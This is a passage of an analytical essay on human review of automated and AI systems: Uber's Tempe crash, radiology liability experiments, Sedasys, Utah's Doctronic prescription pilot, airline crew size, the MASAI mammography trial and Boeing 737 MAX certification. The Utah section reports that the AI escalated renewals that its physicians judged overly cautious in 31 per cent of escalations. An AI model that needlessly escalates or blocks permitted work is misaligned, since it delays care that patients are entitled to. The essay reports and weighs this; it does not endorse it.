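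Tempe therefore doesn't fit the simplest version of Elish's argument, in which a blameless person suffers for a machine's failure. Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been looking at. But her concept requires only that blame not match control, so a negligent operator can still receive more than her share of the blame. The NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of supervising reliable automation, and considers people very poor at watching for its rare failures. Uber could have expected an operator to become distracted, and it had a camera that would have shown this happening. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. These are safety findings, as the NTSB does not assign legal blame.

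The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

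Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019), and the state's governor had already suspended its permission to test there. But Uber had benefited from having Vasquez in the car. Arizona required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain safety and legal conditions. Companies with a person on board were exempt, and Uber filed no declaration. Vasquez's presence also gave Uber's engineers a reason to limit the car's own braking and, after the crash, gave the authorities an individual to pursue. Within days, Tempe's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, while leaving open charges against the driver.

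Uber benefited from having somebody in the driver's seat each time a car went out, even if that person was watching television. Vasquez got a job from the same arrangement, but was later convicted of a crime. None of this proves that Uber employed drivers to have someone to blame. A prototype needs a person who can correct it, and an attentive driver might have saved Herzberg's life.

### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

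A radiologist who uses AI usually makes the final decision herself, and the AI's finding may stay on record beside hers. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. They asked 1,334 members of the public to judge fictional lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest.

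Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes the five versions of each story. One left out AI. The other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether the participants learned how often it makes mistakes. In the brain-bleed case, they sided with the patient as follows:

- just over 56 per cent of the time when there was no AI
- 50 per cent of the time when the AI had also missed the bleed
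- nearly 75 per cent of the time when the AI had found it
- about a third of the time when the AI had also missed it and they learned how often its all-clear results are wrong.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. She gained little protection when the AI had agreed with her, and the gap between 56 and 50 per cent may well be chance. Her case suffered a good deal when the AI had been right. Telling jurors about error rates also helped a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted the AI, as Bernstein explains in the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). He suspects that people otherwise think of AI as magic and expect it to be right every time.

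Some of the extra blame seems reasonable, because a correct warning shows that the bleed was detectable, and a careful doctor should take a warning seriously. But jurors see only the case that went to court. If the AI also flags many healthy scans, a good radiologist has to dismiss most of its warnings, and her correct dismissals don't lead to lawsuits. Without the AI's error rate, jurors can't tell whether she ignored a reliable system or one that often flags healthy scans.

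This pattern resembles the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model for mistakes made against the algorithm's advice. If real juries behaved like these participants, a radiologist who missed a bleed would be about a third more likely to lose in court when an AI had flagged it (75 per cent against 56). She could protect herself through a form of defensive refusal, ordering another scan for every patient the AI flags, including those she is confident are healthy.

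### Two readings of the same scan

Bernstein's group then asked whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects the blame they receive. *Nature Health* published this follow-up in March 2026, and the details here come from its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a drug that can worsen bleeding and suffered irreversible brain damage.

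In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. When she read it once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) decided that she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when she read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same fictional case. The extra reading may therefore cancel most of the extra blame for contradicting the AI, though comparing separate experiments gives only a rough estimate.

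The second reading improved the radiologist's legal position by 22 percentage points, although it didn't help this patient because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A hospital could therefore gain legal protection by requiring a recorded first reading, even if its radiologists rushed through it and put their effort into the second.

The participants had a sensible reason for their response, since the duty of care concerns how a doctor works and a careful doctor can still miss a bleed. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that jurors may see two readings as deliberate professional judgement and a single reading as passive deference to the AI. Deference is an odd word for overruling the AI, but a single reading leaves no evidence that the radiologist formed an independent opinion.

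A first reading without AI may also make patients safer. Once a radiologist has seen the AI's answer, she may look for signs that confirm it. Bernstein says his group has found that AI errors led radiologists to make mistakes on scans they had judged correctly alone. Recording a first opinion preserves what the radiologist noticed before the AI could influence her. This takes more reading time, and the benefit depends on how seriously she takes the first look. Researchers could measure the benefit by having several radiologists read the same scans with and without this first reading and counting the errors. The mock-juror study could not measure it because every participant read about the same error.

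According to a news report (AJMC, 2026), nobody yet knows whether double reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The record could even hurt the radiologist. If she noted a possible bleed on her own and then dropped it because the AI found nothing, her first reading would be evidence against her.

### The doctor who follows the advice

In 2019, legal scholars argued that malpractice law favours standard care, so doctors would take a legal risk by accepting unusual advice from an AI system. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea in March 2020 on about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a cancer patient whose doctor either followed or rejected an AI system's advice, and gave either a standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one five times as large. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.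 Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors. It included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American malpractice cases often go before a lay jury. The table gives the average ratings, and higher numbers mean less blame.

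| Dose and AI advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

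For a given dose, every group gave a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it. The AI's recommendation raised Americans' ratings by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the doctor gave, and by 0.42 points in 2023. The fall could mean people have become less impressed by AI, but the samples may also differ. The differences were smaller still among the German public, at 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. The 0.07-point difference is too small to count as real.

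The German doctors gave a colleague who followed the AI about the same rating whether the dose was standard or unusual. If experts like them advise a court, following an AI recommendation could protect a doctor nearly as well as following standard practice does. This result is tentative because the analysis included only 248 doctors, all from university hospitals.

Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law might encourage doctors to use AI advice, not discourage them as scholars had feared. That is good for patients if the advice is better than the doctor's judgement. But if the doctor has noticed something the AI missed, the same incentive makes it legally safer for her to keep quiet about it.

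### From survey answers to courtrooms and clinics

All these experiments recorded people's responses to a short written story, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates before it decides. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases never reach a jury because the parties settle privately. Jurors' attitudes can still affect a settlement, since each side considers what a jury would probably have decided. The experiments are better evidence about the direction of blame than about how often doctors would lose.

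They also begin after the harm has happened. A doctor's legal risk depends on both how likely harm is and how people will judge her for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment harms 2 per cent of patients if the doctor follows the AI and 1 per cent if she overrides it, and that she is liable for half of the harms in the first case and three-quarters in the second. Her overall risk of liability is 1 per cent if she follows the AI and 0.75 per cent if she overrides it, so overriding is still safer despite the harsher jurors, provided her medical judgement is right. The harsher judgement for overriding should matter most when she is only slightly more confident in her own view than in the machine's.

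Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed studies, told Penn State that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too serious. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs. This is plausible, but Baird is describing an incentive and gives no count of the tests that radiologists order.

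Surveys show that many radiologists worry about lawsuits. In one survey that *Radiologist burnout* reviews, more than 52 per cent of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, making it the third most common source. In another, by the European Society of Radiology, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility if an AI system contributed to a bad outcome, and a further 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a lawyer could find a dismissed warning years later. However, these worries may not affect which tests radiologists order.

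A further test after an AI warning can also be good medicine, because the warning gives the radiologist new information. The test is defensive when she thinks it is not worth doing but orders it to protect herself. Hospital records could help separate the two cases. If AI warnings led to many more tests but a shrinking share of those tests found disease, defensive ordering would be a likely explanation, along with over-trust in the machine. Comparing test orders before and after a change in liability rules, with the same AI and similar patients, would be more informative, because the change should affect fear of lawsuits but not over-trust. It is hard to learn much from the number of overrides alone, since a low number could result from fear, trust or an accurate machine.

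### Feeling responsible

Overseers also hold themselves responsible, and this can make them careful even when nobody would blame them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined how this sense of responsibility depends on how many choices a person has. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI never removed the correct action. In the final situation, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one.

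Participants with only one available action made the best decisions, as expected, and were the fastest. They felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, and less sure that they had caused it or understood the situation. Among participants with two, four or six actions, the number of actions made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt or how well they chose. Participants' views of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same however many actions were available.

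The participants had no experience of the job and nothing real was at stake, so a professional might respond differently. The result still suggests a drawback to asking someone only to confirm a machine's choice. Participants with one available action were allowed to refuse it, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions. An overseer in this position may feel that the outcome is not really hers, and so have less reason of her own to be careful. The deployer's records would still show that she approved it, so she would be no less exposed to blame.

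Faas and colleagues cautiously suggest that an AI can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility if it leaves them a meaningful choice. They also warn that designers could add pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but cannot change the result. Their own final test came close to this, because no action could have saved the drone, yet participants who had two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. Earlier crashes may also have influenced their answers. But if people judge their responsibility by how many options they have, a deployer could make an overseer feel more responsible without giving her any more control.

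## Do professions defend human review to protect patients and passengers, or their own jobs?

Medical boards, professional associations and unions usually represent doctors and pilots in debates over whether the law should require their approval. Many members of these groups would lose work if a machine could act alone. The groups nearly always appeal to safety, often with good reason. A pilot who insists on a second pilot is protecting a colleague's salary, but she also has a personal stake in safety because she would be on board in a crash.

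A financial interest is therefore a reason to look for evidence that doesn't rest on the objector's word, but it doesn't show that the objection is wrong. Companies that want to remove the reviewer need the same scrutiny, because they profit from the saving. Four questions can help to separate concern for safety from self-interest.

| Question | Answer that suggests concern for safety | Answer that suggests self-interest |
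|---|---|---|
| Does the objection follow measured error rates? | It is strongest where the machine does worse than people | It is equally strong everywhere, or compares the machine with an ideal person |
| Does it weaken as evidence arrives? | Objectors say in advance which results would satisfy them | Their demands grow whenever somebody meets them |
| Would the objector accept review by someone else? | Any competent reviewer will do | Only a member of the profession will do |
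| Who earns money from the review? | Not the objector | The objector or her colleagues |

None of these is decisive alone. An honest anaesthesiologist may reject other reviewers because she believes they lack the training. Someone who fears a rare disaster can't cite a measured error rate, because a trial of ordinary size will contain few disasters or none. Knowing who has money at stake shows who has a motive, but not that anyone acted on it.

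### The Sedasys sedation machine

Ethicon, part of Johnson & Johnson, made Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. It delivered propofol, a fast-acting sedative, into a vein while monitoring the patient's oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. A gastroenterologist or nurse could operate it, so a hospital could offer propofol without an anaesthesia professional in the room.

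Anaesthesiologists objected that propofol, which no drug can reverse, can quickly take a patient from sedation into general anaesthesia, in which she may stop breathing. Somebody who can rescue her has to be close by. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had safety concerns and rejected the machine in 2010.

The main trial, by Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid, which the endoscopy team gave without an anaesthesiologist. Patients on Sedasys had smaller drops in blood oxygen and recovered faster. About 5.8 per cent had an adverse event, compared with 8.7 per cent of the others.

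These results favoured the machine but didn't resolve the anaesthesiologists' objections. Nobody in the comparison group received propofol from an anaesthesiologist, so the trial could not show whether the machine was as safe as an anaesthesiologist. It was also too small to rule out rare emergencies. Even if none of some 500 patients suffers a particular emergency, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 165.

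The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 with strict conditions. According to *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, an anaesthesia provider had to be on call for emergencies, and patients had to be fairly healthy. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the American Society of Anesthesiologists' review of the device, said it was unclear whether "on call" meant in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building. A hospital would save less money if the provider had to stay closer.

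Payment rules reduced the saving further. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider could bill a separate professional fee, whereas the hospital and gastroenterologist paid for the machine's supplies out of the fixed payment they received for the whole procedure. A hospital that chose the cheaper option therefore paid more itself, after spending up to $200,000 on the machine. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but the extra supplies and longer set-up led it to restrict the machine to people who were hard to sedate by traditional methods.

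Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in 2016 and denied that safety was the reason. An insider told the Wall Street Journal that interest had never met expectations, and Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business at the time. Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures, reported better efficiency and satisfaction. The hospital's head of gastroenterology said the company had called the decision purely economic.

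Poor sales and payment rules explain the withdrawal better than professional opposition does, though the opposition may still have contributed if it influenced the conditions that shrank the market. Some of the people who stressed the dangers also sold the alternative. William Landess, who told AORN that it was "safer and smarter to have an anesthesia provider", directed a hospital group's anaesthesia services. Apfelbaum, by contrast, was disappointed by the withdrawal, despite his profession's initial hesitance. Even without lobbying, the payment system gave hospitals a reason to bring in an anaesthesia provider, whether or not she made sedation safer.

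### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since 2025, Utah has let an AI system perform a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. The system, a chatbot run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose. The patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The chatbot also checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, then either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

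The state and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, and the service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
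- For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Doctronic employs or contracts the physicians who do this. Their future work depends on the company they check, and that company needs them to agree with the AI at a high rate to reach the next phase. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also promised not to take action against a physician for relying on the AI when she acts only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. The office has since written, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Patients can still sue, but a physician who is paid for her name and runs little risk to her licence has a weak incentive to read closely.

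### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals.

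All 11 people who signed the letter were physicians or physician assistants. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June list two members of the public on the board, and neither signed. The letter therefore came only from members whose professions do the work in question, though this doesn't prove that the public members disagreed with it.

State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every refill, and wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also denied any financial interest in the outcome, reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that its members should have deliberated in a public meeting.

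The board's letter compared the AI with careful human review but gave no error rate for either. Many ordinary renewals get much less attention. In its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), the Office of AI Policy described clinicians covering for colleagues who work through queues of refill requests with little review of each one, though it conceded that precise national data are limited. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval.

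The office acknowledged that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her. Missing laboratory results also matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service treats. A chatbot with only dispensing records could easily make the mistake of renewing a blood-pressure drug for somebody whose kidneys have begun to fail.

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised much more specific concerns about drugs for irregular heartbeat, bleeding from blood thinners, and steroids and diuretics when records were incomplete. The office took up these concerns, proposing to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and to require questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Objections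 that distinguish flecainide from an allergy pill are better evidence of concern for safety than a claim that every refill needs a doctor, because that claim would protect the same amount of work however safe the drug was.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no refill work to lose, also supported the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), whose members do have work at stake, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Such oversight protects patients if physicians catch the AI's mistakes, but it preserves physicians' work whether or not they do.

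Whether a reviewer other than a physician would do is less clear. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the argument that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas Doctronic can't. This supports a human check without requiring a physician. But the argument appeared in a publication for pharmacists, who would gain the role.

### What the physicians' agreement shows

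The state published the first five months' results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of requests, and physicians considered 31 per cent of these escalations overly cautious.

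| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Renew | Both wanted more information | 2 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour because a second physician saw a recommendation only if the first had questioned it. The extra review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the 66 renewals that the first had accepted, they might have questioned some of those too. The 91 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, although it still depends on reviewers whom Doctronic pays.

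State officials concluded that the AI escalates too much and were content with that. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, calls the overcaution "good". The office wrote in the data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, that less overcaution would eventually improve access but that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

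Whether 31 per cent is too many depends on how each kind of error affects patients, which the figures leave out. An unnecessary escalation means a wait and a telehealth appointment, which Doctronic arranged for escalated cases according to the data sheet reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). A renewal that should have been escalated could put the patient in hospital. The company's own physicians judged which escalations were needless. If they had wanted to preserve work for doctors, they had good reason to call the escalations justified, so their answers count against a simple story of job protection. But their employer may benefit when they call escalations needless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its agreements ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but each escalation takes up a physician's time, and unless patients pay for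 that time, Doctronic saves money by escalating less.

Evidence about harm was reassuring but limited. After about three months, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incident. Disagreements between the AI and physicians carried anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits either, and it has started an independent evaluation.

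### From protest to working group

The board has since moved from demanding suspension to helping with the review. In June it discussed forming a working group with the Office of AI Policy, and that group now meets regularly and comments on new proposals. The board's objection may have weakened as evidence arrived, but its loudest complaint had been that nobody consulted it, and now it is consulted. Consultation gave the board both status and influence over safety, so we can't tell from its change of position which mattered more.

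The consultation changed the pilot. Doctronic's list of drugs no longer included flecainide or butalbital, a headache medicine. The company originally needed 250 patients in total to leave the first phase. It now needs 250 renewals within each group of medicines and the office's approval. Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue after that.

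Utah has also approved other companies, including Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98 per cent agreement with physicians in its first phase and more than 99 per cent in its second. Doctronic's early results would miss the first target even on the generous 97 per cent count, though the two pilots may measure agreement differently. A strict target also gives the company more reason to want reviewers who readily agree with its system.

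In September 2026 Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, but according to the state, two independent physicians must approve prescriptions at this stage. For the next 500 patients, physicians review the AI's prescriptions daily after it has issued them, and later they check a weekly sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot. August AI, another refill service, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic-floor therapy, had approval but had not begun by early October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on to the state's experiment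 by then.

### How many pilots does an airliner need?

Pilots' unions have fought over human review for longer than doctors have. One dispute, now settled, was about crew size. Many early jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. As automation took over that work, manufacturers designed new airliners for two people. The US Air Line Pilots Association wanted a third crew member for safety and threatened to stop flying.

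In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration. It concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767, and that safety did not justify adding a third. Airlines had by then flown smaller jets with two-person crews for more than a decade, so the task force could examine their record. The pilots' union had agreed in advance to accept the findings, and it did. That suggests its members cared about more than their jobs, although striking against the findings would have been hard to defend in public.

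The current debate is about whether to go from two pilots to one. One proposal would have a single pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests. Another, further off, would have only one pilot for the whole flight. Unions, including the European Cockpit Association, say that airlines and manufacturers want to save money at the expense of safety. The unions argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other falls ill.

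The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which has no pilots' jobs to protect, reached a similar conclusion about current aircraft. Research it published in June 2025 found that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as flying with two. The researchers were concerned about detecting when a lone pilot is incapacitated, about fatigue, and about the grogginess of a colleague who has just woken up. A lone pilot who goes to the toilet also leaves nobody at the controls. The agency turned to studying whether better cockpit technology could make two-pilot flights safer.

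The unions had jobs at stake in both disputes, so their interest can't explain why outside experts rejected their case in 1981 and largely supported it in 2025. The evidence was different in 2025. Removing the flight engineer had left two pilots who could check each other, but removing one of them would end that check, and no airline has a long record of flying large passenger jets with a single pilot. The regulator's objection is based on present cockpit design, so a better design could remove it, but would be less likely to satisfy a union that demands two pilots at all times, whatever the technology.

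### Paying a doctor to supervise a nurse

Supervision of nurse practitioners comes closer to paying someone purely for being consulted. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose illness and prescribe drugs. Many American states let them practise only under an agreement with a physician, and some physicians charge for signing one. The physician may review a sample of charts and never meet the patients.

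Kleiner, Marier and colleagues found in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016) that the price of a routine child check-up fell by 3 to 16 per cent when states relaxed such rules. They detected no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Both measures are blunt, since few check-ups affect whether a baby lives, but they show no sign that the required supervision had been preventing serious harm.

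Other evidence gives physicians a better argument. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied emergency departments for American veterans, where nurse practitioners could work without supervision. Their patients stayed about 11 per cent longer than physicians' patients and had about 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. This suggests that a physician's skill is valuable in difficult cases. But the study compared nurse practitioners with physicians, not supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones, so it doesn't show that a physician's signature on somebody else's chart is valuable. A rule that sends hard cases to physicians could capture most of the benefit without paying them to countersign the easy ones.

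### Measuring what a second reader adds

Breast screening shows how to test a human reviewer's contribution directly. In Sweden and much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each scan for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

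To learn which cancers each method missed, the researchers waited to see which women developed *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| Result | Two radiologists | AI with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
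| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading in the AI group. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may never have caused symptoms. But the share of clear results was unchanged, so the method did not find the extra cancers by recalling many more healthy women.

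MASAI supports replacing the second reader with AI on most scans, but not removing the first, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also didn't isolate the value of a second human reader once AI is in use, which would require randomly assigning AI-assisted scans to one radiologist or two. Radiologists helped run the trial even though its result could cut their profession's work nearly in half, so a professional stake in human review doesn't necessarily prevent people from testing it.

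Utah's pilot could borrow this method. Its agreement rates show how often a physician and the AI reach the same answer, but when they differ, only the patient's later health can help settle which was right. The state could randomly assign the AI's recommended renewals either to a physician or straight to the pharmacy, then compare hospital admissions and other harms between the two groups. This would require far more patients than the pilot's early phases include. If a renewal caused serious harm once in a thousand cases, the 1,000 patients in Doctronic's second phase would include about one such case.

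## What does aviation certification show about reviewers who depend on the company they check?

Doctronic's physicians in Utah check the company that pays them. American aircraft makers have used a much larger version of this arrangement for decades, and two crashes led to an unusually detailed record of how it worked at Boeing.

Before airlines can fly a new airliner in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer submits certification plans listing the safety rules that apply and the tests or analyses it will use to show compliance. It must then show that the design complies, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate many of these findings to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own employees.

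The fullest account of Boeing's reviewers is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They openly criticize both Boeing and the FAA, but they quote internal emails and interviews at length.

### Who appoints, pays and removes the reviewers

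The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to make findings on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the agency created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises companies instead of individuals. An experienced company can choose its own reviewers with little FAA involvement. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 of them. Boeing's managers and advisers also handled most communication with the FAA, which had wanted fewer inquiries from individual reviewers.

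The FAA can remove a reviewer who does the job badly, but it rarely does, and the process is slow. In one case under the older system, it became concerned about an engineer's work in 1997 but didn't end his appointment until 2001. A reviewer's employer, by contrast, can respond to an unwelcome finding at the next pay review.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that reviewers under the older one "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they stopped deciding as the FAA would. Under ODA, he said, that check was gone. This is one person's recollection, but it describes how incentives changed. A reviewer's career had depended on the FAA's trust and now depended mainly on Boeing's, so Boeing controlled both the work under review and the reviewer's future assignments.

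### Why the FAA delegates

In 2019 the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, of whom only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 reviewers for every FAA engineer. The FAA would need far more staff to make every finding itself, and they would struggle to know the aircraft as well as the manufacturer does. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for these reasons. The FAA has delegated for more than 50 years, and ODA was meant to leave familiar, low-risk items to companies so that FAA specialists could concentrate on new and critical ones.

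The safety record also supports delegation. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, in a country with more than 10 million commercial flights a year. But good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to that record too, and it excludes both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

In practice, companies did much more than the routine work. According to FAA data, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors had warned in February 2017 that trusting a for-profit company always to make correct findings "contradicts human nature". Their members stood to lose work if companies did more of the reviewing, but the warning proved correct for an aircraft that the FAA certified a month later.

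### How MCAS passed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Each aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

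Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speeds and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The table shows the steps in the software's approval.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to an unwanted activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing has found no record of sharing this result |
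| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a reviewer agrees | Staff give MCAS no special emphasis |
| December 2015 | A reviewer asks whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble | The question never reaches the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS | Test pilots learn of it, but the offices overseeing Boeing and pilot training do not |
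| June 2016 | The same reviewer asks colleagues to examine repeated activation, and they find "no real requirement violation" | The concern never reaches the agency |
| December 2016 | Boeing has submitted its safety analysis of the stabiliser system | Staff accept it and delegate its approval to Boeing |
| January 2017 | Boeing submits its safety analysis of the automatic flight controls | Staff reject it pending corrections, but delegate final approval to Boeing |
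| March 2017 | Boeing receives its certificate | The agency certifies the MAX |

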